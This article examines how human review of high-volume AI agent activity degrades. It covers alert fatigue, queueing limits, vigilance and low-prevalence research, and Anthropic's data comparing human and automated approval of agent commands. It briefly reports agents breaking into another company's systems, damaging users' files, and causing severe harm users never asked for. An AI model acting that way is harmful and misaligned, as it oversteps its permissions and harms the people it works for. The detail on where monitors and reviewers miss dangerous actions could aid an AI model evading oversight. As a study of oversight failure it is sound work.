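# Alert fatigue and human review of high-volume AI agent activity

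## Why do AI agents produce more events than people can review?

Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to alerts and respond to them less after seeing many, most of them false or unimportant. Hospitals, industrial control rooms and computer security teams have struggled with it for decades. It now also affects people who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on a computer, while an ordinary chatbot only writes answers. Agents run commands, edit files and send messages faster than people can read, and nearly all of these actions are harmless. A person assigned to stop the rare dangerous action therefore spends most of their time reviewing harmless ones.

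### The agent's loop and the three moments of review

An agent's core is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which by itself only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes how software around the model, called the harness, turns it into an agent by running a loop of three steps. The model plans how to make progress on the task, the harness converts the model's output into a real action, and the result goes back to the model as new input.

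Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent might list the files in a folder, open three of them, change a line in one, run the test, get an error, change another line and run the test again. That single request for a small repair led to eight actions. An action here is a single step that affects the world or retrieves something from it. An event is anything someone might have to look at, including actions, requests, messages and alerts.

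The harness can stop the loop with a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve or reject an action before the agent takes it. Reid and colleagues describe such approval checkpoints as governing an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it can choose and execute actions without human involvement.

With a permission prompt, a person reviews an action before the agent takes it. This is the safest time to review because the reviewer can prevent the harm outright, but it also causes the most delay because the agent stands idle until someone answers. A person can instead watch during the run and interrupt when something looks wrong. The agent doesn't have to wait, but the person has to be looking at the right moment. Review after the run means reading the log or the finished product. The reviewer can take their time and see everything the agent did, though the agent may already have deleted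 the data or sent the message. In practice people combine these methods. For example, a programmer might let an agent run freely in a test copy of the software, and a colleague then checks the finished code before any customer uses it.

Whenever a system passes a case to a person, that is an escalation, and the cases waiting for a person form a review queue.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Most of the trouble with alerts follows from simple arithmetic. If 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are dangerous, is 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the danger is real. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

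If a reviewer checks every action and has a catch rate of 90%, the reviewer flags 9 of the 10 dangerous actions and lets one through, a miss rate of 10%. The reviewer also has a false alarm rate of 1%, which is the share of harmless actions that get flagged. Since there are 9,990 harmless actions, the reviewer flags about 100 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
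| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

There are about 109 alerts, and 9 of them are real. The precision, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, is about 8%, so about eleven of every twelve alerts a person reviews are false alarms.

With base rate b, catch rate c and false alarm rate f, the general formula is:

precision = c·b / (c·b + f·(1 − b))

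Improving the catch rate barely helps, since even a perfect one gives 10 real alerts out of 110, or 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% helps far more, leaving 9 real alerts out of 19, close to half. The base rate of dangerous actions matters just as much. If the agents become safer, so that only one action in 100,000 is dangerous, only about one in 1,100 of the same reviewer's alerts is real. Safer agents therefore make each alert less likely to be real, unless the false alarm rate falls along with the base rate.

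### Where the volume comes from

The example above assumed 10,000 actions. How quickly agents reach that number depends on how many steps a task takes, how long an agent runs without a person involved, how many agents run at once, and whether agents can start other agents.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, the median stretch of work without human intervention was about 45 seconds and stayed fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Agents have become considerably more capable since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the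 model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR measures how long a task would take a skilled person. An agent may finish it much sooner, which would leave the reviewer with two days' worth of human work in a shorter and denser log.

Running agents in parallel multiplies the number of events. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than people worked until June 2026, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. A growing number of researchers were running four or more agents at once. Over the preceding six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

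In a safety experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents worked in parallel on an open research problem for a combined total of over 800 hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. One person watching all of that work in real time, forty hours a week, would need more than twenty weeks.

Agents can also start other agents and hand each a part of the task. OpenAI's concurrency figures include these subagents, and Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into nine categories, one of which covers orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines. When people start every agent, the number of agents depends partly on how many people have time to start them. When agents start other agents, a single instruction can produce any number of streams of events, and the person who gave it may not know how many.

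Anthropic has published the most detailed count so far. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026; Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the figure at over 30,000. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, and it analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for some 17,000 people.

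The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, which comes to roughly 21,000 blocks in the month, or nearly 700 a day. This fraction is not a base rate in the sense above, because the blocks include false alarms and leave out whatever the monitor missed. A separate system later reads transcripts, the full records of agents' runs. It flags around 100,000 of them a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person. These are all Anthropic's own figures. The 50 is the number of cases its system passes on to people, and nobody outside the company can check how many deserved a person's attention.

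### What happens to the people on the other side

In October 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, a report based on employment records, usage data, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. By August, the agents that employees directed were working about six hours for every hour the employees worked, and in the research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

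Some of the staff's effort has moved to managing AI. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. In an April 2026 survey, 20% of employees said their work had shifted from doing tasks to managing Claudes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one engineer who described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

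None of this measures how much working time people spend reviewing agents. The 22% is a share of sessions, and it covers writing instructions as well as checking results. Perhaps the most telling figure is that agents spend around 80% of interactive session time waiting for human instructions, decisions, feedback or approvals. Some of that waiting surely happens while people are away from their desks, but the figure is consistent with human attention being the scarce resource.

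Better evidence of what fails when output outgrows review comes from outside the AI companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

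To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer first used an AI tool, then subtracted the change among other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% at first use and kept climbing as developers used the tools more. They cautiously estimate that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. The raw average, which includes every other trend at the company, rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer.

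Across the whole company the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people acting as reviewers grew 1.5 times. The load per reviewer roughly doubled, and the items themselves got longer (the median went from 35 changed lines to 61). This is what happened to review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
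| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

Careful review per person hardly changed, even though the share of commented reviews fell from 39% to 21%. The total grew to 3.1 times its earlier size, so there were about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, from 1.5 times as many reviewers. In the same study, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and the additional volume went to silent approvals and to machines.

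A silent approval does not prove that nobody read the code. The share of merged changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. In the week or two after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same code repository than a new feature. This is only a coarse sign that the change had not needed repair. He and colleagues treat these results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because such measures do not capture security incidents or defects that emerge slowly. The measures are even weaker evidence about dangerous actions, which are so rare that a company could go months without one whether its review was good or bad. The review figures are also simple trends at one company, without the before-and-after comparison that supports the productivity result. That company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it.

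Tony Garcia, the chief information and security officer of the financial technology company Infineo, says in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that his team's agents produce dozens of pull requests in a day. He guesses that 99% of what a reviewer sees is fine, and his impression is that people get used to approving.

### Why queues grow suddenly

It would be natural to expect that review slows down gradually as agents multiply. Queues behave differently.

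Suppose 50 agents each make 20 tool calls an hour, for a total of 1,000 actions. If a rule escalates 10% of those actions to people, 100 cases arrive every hour. At two minutes per case, each hour brings 200 minutes of reviewing, enough to occupy 3.3 people working without pauses, interruptions or second looks. Twenty calls an hour is not an extreme rate. Anthropic's billion decisions in August, spread over 30,000 agents running around the clock, would come to about 45 an hour each, if both counts cover the same agents.

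Four reviewers ought to be enough, then. Whether they are depends on how long cases wait, and the simplest model in queueing theory gives an idea of this. There is one reviewer. Cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the reviewer can handle μ per hour on average, individual cases vary randomly in length, and the reviewer takes them in order of arrival. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is then:

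W = 1/(μ − λ)

A reviewer who needs two minutes per case has μ = 30.

| Cases arriving per hour (λ) | Share of time busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |
| 30 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

When the rate rises by about a fifth, from 24 cases an hour to 29, the delay becomes six times as long because cases do not arrive evenly. Sometimes several come at once, and the reviewer can only clear the backlog with spare capacity. At 24 cases an hour, the reviewer can handle six extra cases an hour, but at 29 only one.

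If the four reviewers in the example split the work evenly, each receives 25 cases an hour, and the average case takes 12 minutes, including the wait. With 55 agents instead of 50, the average rises to 24 minutes. With 60, the queue never clears. A shared queue shortens the waits because whoever is free takes the next case, but the four reviewers can still handle at most 120 cases an hour.

The model leaves out an important effect of reviewing actions before they happen. An agent waiting for an answer makes no further requests, which limits the queue but leaves agents idle. Anthropic's 80% waiting time fits this pattern, though it could have other causes.

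The other, more worrying omission is that people can speed up. If a reviewer starts spending thirty seconds on each case instead of two minutes, μ rises from 30 to 120 cases an hour and the backlog disappears. On a chart of waiting times, this looks the same as a great improvement. The pressure to speed up is strongest when the queue is longest, and because nearly every case is harmless, approving without reading will almost always turn out to be correct. High volume can lead in this way to approval fatigue, which is alert fatigue in people who answer permission prompts.

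### How much one person can handle

The two minutes per case were an assumption. Refineries, chemical plants and power stations had to estimate how many alarms an operator can handle long before there were AI agents. The usual benchmarks come from EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. For steady operation, EEMUA 191 rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable, one every two minutes as likely to be too demanding, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2 similarly treats an average of about six alarms an hour per operator as acceptable and about twelve as the most that is manageable. More than ten alarms within ten minutes count as an alarm flood.

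At full load, the reviewer in the queue example gets one case every two minutes, or 30 an hour, which is too many by the control-room benchmark of six to twelve an hour. At the benchmark rate, the 100 escalations would require between 8 and 17 people instead of 3.3.

The comparison is rough because a plant alarm requires a diagnosis and usually some physical intervention from an operator who has other duties, while many permission prompts need only a few seconds' thought. The benchmarks also come mostly from experience in control rooms and don't establish the rate at which people begin to miss things. But an agent's request can be as hard to judge as any alarm. Two minutes may not be ample time to decide whether a command that deletes a folder is safe, since the reviewer may have to find out what is in the folder, who uses it and why the agent asked to delete it.

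Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that can affect whole systems of agents. In the terms of the queue, oversight saturates when λ, the rate at which cases arrive, reaches μ, the rate at which people can judge them. Every further case then has to wait, go through unread or go to a machine. The phrase also covers a problem that average rates hide. Several agents acting on each other's outputs can complete a harmful sequence in less time than a single review takes, even when the queue is nearly empty.

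Hiring increases the number of events people can review, but slowly compared with the growth in agents. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, according to NDTV. During part of that year, its agents went from working fewer hours than its employees to working six times as many.

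## What happens to people who watch for rare problems?

Fatigue is the usual explanation when someone approves a dangerous command without reading it, but the word covers at least five different effects. Attention can decline over a long watch. People can miss a problem because it is rare, even when they are rested. They can stop believing an alarm that has often been wrong, stop noticing a warning they have seen too many times, or accept a machine's suggestion because it is usually right. A break helps a tired reviewer, but not one who has good reason to think the alarm is false.

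### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched for the small blips that marked German submarines. They were highly trained and had every reason to do well, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked for an investigation, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory.

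Mackworth's Clock Test replaced the radar screen with a pointer that moved around a blank white face, one step every second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and participants had to report it. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a skip. Over a two-hour session, detection fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly, a loss of performance called the vigilance decrement.

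Participants who took a half-hour break after their first half hour recovered completely. Others had to wait for a telephone message during the task. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but it rose sharply when they received the message to try harder. Telling participants in advance when to expect more signals had no effect.

In later experiments the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15, so changing reviewers every two hours would come too late to prevent most of it. But the decline doesn't always happen. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one study in which people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal, but also several in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. The chapter does not resolve this conflict,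 so it is hard to predict how supervising ten agents at once would affect someone's attention.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two possible causes of a falling catch rate, which the rate alone can't distinguish. Suppose each action gives the reviewer an impression of danger that we can treat as a number. Dangerous actions usually give higher numbers than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap because some harmless deletions look alarming and some harmful ones look routine. The reviewer calls an action dangerous when its number exceeds a threshold.

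Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average harmless action and the average dangerous one, in standard deviations. It measures how well the reviewer can tell them apart. The threshold depends on what the reviewer expects and on how bad each kind of mistake seems. If both kinds of action produce bell curves of equal width, then with catch rate c and false alarm rate f:

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

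Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it. The reviewer in the previous section's example caught 90% of the dangerous actions and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.01) is −2.33, d′ is 3.61. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless action.

The table shows what happens to the same 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, when either the threshold or the sensitivity changes by one standard deviation.

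| Reviewer | d′ | Threshold | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 3.61 | 2.33 | 9 of 10 | about 100 |
| Expects no danger | 3.61 | 3.33 | about 6 of 10 | about 4 |
| Tired | 2.61 | 2.33 | about 6 of 10 | about 100 |
| Tired, told to be more suspicious | 2.61 | 1.33 | 9 of 10 | about 920 |

A reviewer who expects no danger and a tired reviewer miss the same number of dangerous actions and differ only in their false alarms. Becoming more suspicious lets the reviewer who expects no danger match a fresh reviewer's results. It also restores the tired reviewer's catch rate, but with about 920 false alarms. The tired reviewer needs rest or a clearer view of what each action would do.

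A reviewer can also set a strict threshold without being careless. If the fresh reviewer wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, the best threshold would be about 3.7, which lets more than half of the dangerous actions through. A threshold of 2.33 is best only if a miss counts for about 150 times as much as a false alarm. Reviewers who hear complaints whenever they hold up an agent, and hear nothing about what they missed, will probably drift towards the stricter threshold.

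### Why people miss what they rarely see

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) brought this problem into the study of visual search. Participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs that roughly imitated an X-rayed bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

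Experts are also prone to missing rare problems. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half of them showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the session, according to HealthManagement.org's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The two settings also differed in that a false alarm in the session would not have called a healthy woman back for more tests. Still, the radiologists could evidently see many of the cancers that went unreported in the clinic.

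People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who reliably notices when an agent deletes files could overlook a kind of damage that has never come up before.

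*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one (an effect size of 1.80, in units of the spread between participants, where 0.8 counts as large). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2 to 5% of cases, a higher rate than that of dangerous agent actions.

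When targets are rare, people's threshold for saying "dangerous" shifts, and they also stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare. Some misses are accidental. After pressing the "nothing there" key many times in a row, people can press it again before they have finished thinking. When one experiment let participants correct their last answer, the effect of rarity disappeared. But *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that in later studies, corrections helped only marginally when the search was difficult.

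Most other remedies have disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. People detected more rare targets only when they were given short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. These bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they worked by lowering the threshold for reporting a target. Money may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal.

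### Does a long watch reduce sensitivity?

The tired reviewer in the table had lost sensitivity, but researchers have disputed since 1963 whether this really happens during a long watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found only a stricter threshold over time, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the argument through the following decades. By the late 1970s, the prevailing view was that a stricter threshold explained most of the decline in detection, and that sensitivity fell mainly when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found lost sensitivity across many kinds of task, with an average effect size of 0.71 in 138 experimental conditions.

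Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss was an artefact. If people already make almost no false alarms, a stricter threshold can't reduce them further. The catch rate falls while the false alarm rate seems unchanged, so d′ falls as if people had become less sensitive. To test this, they asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals and gave one group some tempting lures, which were animals without four legs. When they compared only the targets with these lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the stricter threshold remained.

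People may also miss problems because their attention lapses for a minute, without becoming stricter or losing the ability to tell danger from safety. When researchers reanalysed one large study with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead of lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think lost sensitivity shouldn't be ruled out entirely, which seems right to me given how much the tasks differ. But a reviewer's misses late in a shift are at least as likely to come from lapses or a stricter threshold as from lost sensitivity.

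The popular idea of "decision fatigue" is that each decision draws on a limited mental reserve, so people choose worse as the day goes on. Klein and Feltmate list resource depletion as one of many explanations for the vigilance decrement, alongside mind-wandering, losing track of the goal and deliberate resting. They expect no single explanation to cover all the findings. Performance jumped after Mackworth's telephone message although nobody had rested, which is hard to explain with the simplest version of the idea. A defender could reply that the message persuaded people to use a reserve they had been holding back. Either way, worse decisions late in the day don't show that a reserve has run out.

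### False alarms and repeated warnings

In the previous section's example, about eleven of every twelve alerts were false, so a reviewer has good reason to doubt the next one. This distrust is a belief about the alarm, and a more accurate alarm should eventually change it. Reviewers can also habituate, which means they respond less to something because it keeps recurring. This can happen even if every warning is correct.

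When a doctor orders a drug in a hospital, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found 6,551 overrides among 7,098 alerts, or 92.2%, at one Saudi hospital in 2020. At two large American medical centres, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. Fatigue with one type of alert can also weaken responses to others, according to the same paper.

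Many overrides are correct, so these rates are less damning than they look. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often in a group of primary care practices, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. At the Saudi hospital, doctors most often said they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. These answers made up about 60% of the reasons given, and the doctors who gave them had apparently read the warning and meant to act on it. The remaining third of the American overrides is more worrying, since some of them exposed patients to heart damage or sharp falls in blood pressure.

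*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* cites studies concluding that excessive alerts lead doctors to disregard even serious ones. Override rates can't show whether doctors do this out of distrust or habituation, because both predict the same behaviour. An experiment could separate the two by changing how often the alerts are right while keeping their number constant, or vice versa.

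### Accepting the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without enough checking. A closely related problem is complacency, which is monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on the two problems, which earlier work had mostly treated separately. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A programmer who writes code while an agent works in another window is in this situation.

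In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separated complacency from automation bias by letting people get used to a decision aid that worked correctly and then making it fail. The aid either gave wrong advice, which tests for automation bias, or gave no advice when it should have, which tests for complacency. An automated reviewer of agent actions can fail in the same two ways, by labeling a harmful command safe or by letting it pass without showing it to anyone.

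### Bainbridge's argument

Bias and habituation develop while people watch. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a slower problem, in which operators lose the skills they need to take over. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the system and step in when it fails. A takeover usually comes when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average but has had less practice than before automation. Physical skills decay without use, and people recall knowledge less readily the less often they use it.

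Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. She also worried that the first generation of supervisors was relying on skills they had learned through years of manual work, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

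A person can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster and considers more factors than they can. They can only judge whether each result seems acceptable. Bainbridge's suggested remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and computers that use methods and speeds the operator can follow, even where this is less efficient.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is an argument with examples, and one of its premises is too strong. She cites Mackworth for the claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's participants got worse in that time, but they still detected many of the signals. Her argument that operators lose skills they don't practice doesn't depend on that premise.

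### What carries over to approving an agent's actions

None of the experiments above involved AI agents, unlike Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, which the next section covers. Some of the effects above are more relevant than others to approving agents' actions.

The classic vigilance decrement fits permission prompts rather poorly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use fleeting signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also stays until someone answers it, so a moment's inattention doesn't necessarily cause a miss. Mackworth's results apply more directly to a person who watches an agent's actions scroll past and has to interrupt in time.

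The low-prevalence effect fits agent review much better, because reviewers work at their own pace and nearly all cases are harmless. Feedback probably makes the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people's threshold shifted more when they learned after every case whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, the threshold moved the other way, and people began to count borderline cases as targets. A reviewer who approves commands and sees the work continue normally gets something close to constant feedback that they were right, even when a command has done damage that nobody has noticed yet.

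Habituation should carry over to permission prompts too, since they look much alike and arrive far more often than most drug alerts. Distrust depends on whether the prompt is a warning. A prompt that appears before every command doesn't indicate that anything is wrong, so it can't lose credibility the way a monitor's danger alert can. Automation bias becomes likely when the agent explains why its command is safe or an automated reviewer recommends approval.

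Bainbridge's problem would take months or years to appear. A programmer who now approves database commands can often spot a bad one because they used to write such commands. Someone who has only ever approved them may read every prompt carefully and still not recognise the dangerous one.

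## How well do people review agents' actions in practice?

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked people on its individual and team plans to approve each action. New sessions now start in auto mode, in which a separate AI model approves or blocks actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with an experiment on how well people review permission prompts and data on how Claude Code's users respond to them.

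### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code, and they knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

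Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. With this many testers, chance could plausibly move the human figure by about two percentage points either way, too little to explain the gap.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could a difference between testers. People who approve without reading go through prompts faster, so they may make up more of the testers who reached a dangerous command that late.

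The 17% is perhaps more surprising. About five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had seen many prompts, so tiredness during the session can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving from their own work. Others may have reasoned, reasonably, that a command couldn't hurt anything that mattered in a test environment, though that wouldn't be true of a company's live database. On the other hand, people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated.

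It's also unclear how many of the testers could have recognised the danger. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in the chart's caption, which the developer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog.

The lack of a false alarm rate is a larger gap in the results, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, or how many the automated reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions.

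### What people added to the automated reviewer

Anthropic reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed 6 that people refused. The remaining counts can be calculated by subtracting these from the totals.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
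| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the testers or the automated reviewer had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The automated reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers added just over half a percentage point. Both missed 110 commands, which make up most of the 11% that Willison points out auto mode would still have let through.

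People added less to the automated reviewer than their 13.6% catch rate would predict. If their misses had been independent of the automated reviewer's, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they refused only 6. They caught about 5% of the commands that the automated reviewer missed and 15% of the rest, which suggests that some commands looked harmless to both.

The tiny gain applies to these testers, who probably read few of the prompts. If reviewers had caught half of the 116, the combined rate would have risen to about 94%. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way if they knew a machine was checking too, but they might well read even less.

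### A 97% approval rate

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve them by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people read the prompts they approve. The reviewer in the first section's example, who caught 90% of dangerous actions, flagged about 109 of 10,000 actions and approved the other 98.9%. A careful reviewer of mostly harmless actions would therefore approve a larger share than Claude Code's users do, and someone who never reads anything would approve 100%. Finding out whether people read the prompts requires knowing which ones they reject, not just how many.

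Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This is better evidence that people pay attention to some requests, but the two rejection rates measure different things. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and a user can reject it because they prefer another approach, without noticing any danger. Nobody has shown that these users would spot a harmful step in the middle of a plan.

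Settings files are clearer evidence, because they record people's decisions to stop reviewing. An allow-rule lets matching commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for Bash, the program the agent uses to run typed commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a particular programming language, such as Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, such a rule allows nearly everything. If these percentages are of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

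Sixty-two percent of all users had either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Some of this is sensible, since a programmer who runs an agent in a disposable copy of a project may have nothing to protect.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. Reading the prompt more carefully would not reveal what that code does. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often automatic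 approval leads to damage.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to sessions in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured the severity of any harm, with 7 standing for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manual approval sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

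Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In the same announcement, Anthropic recommends that people still manually review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. If careful users were already doing this in May, manual sessions would include more work that could cause production-level damage, and the comparison would make manual approval look worse than it is.

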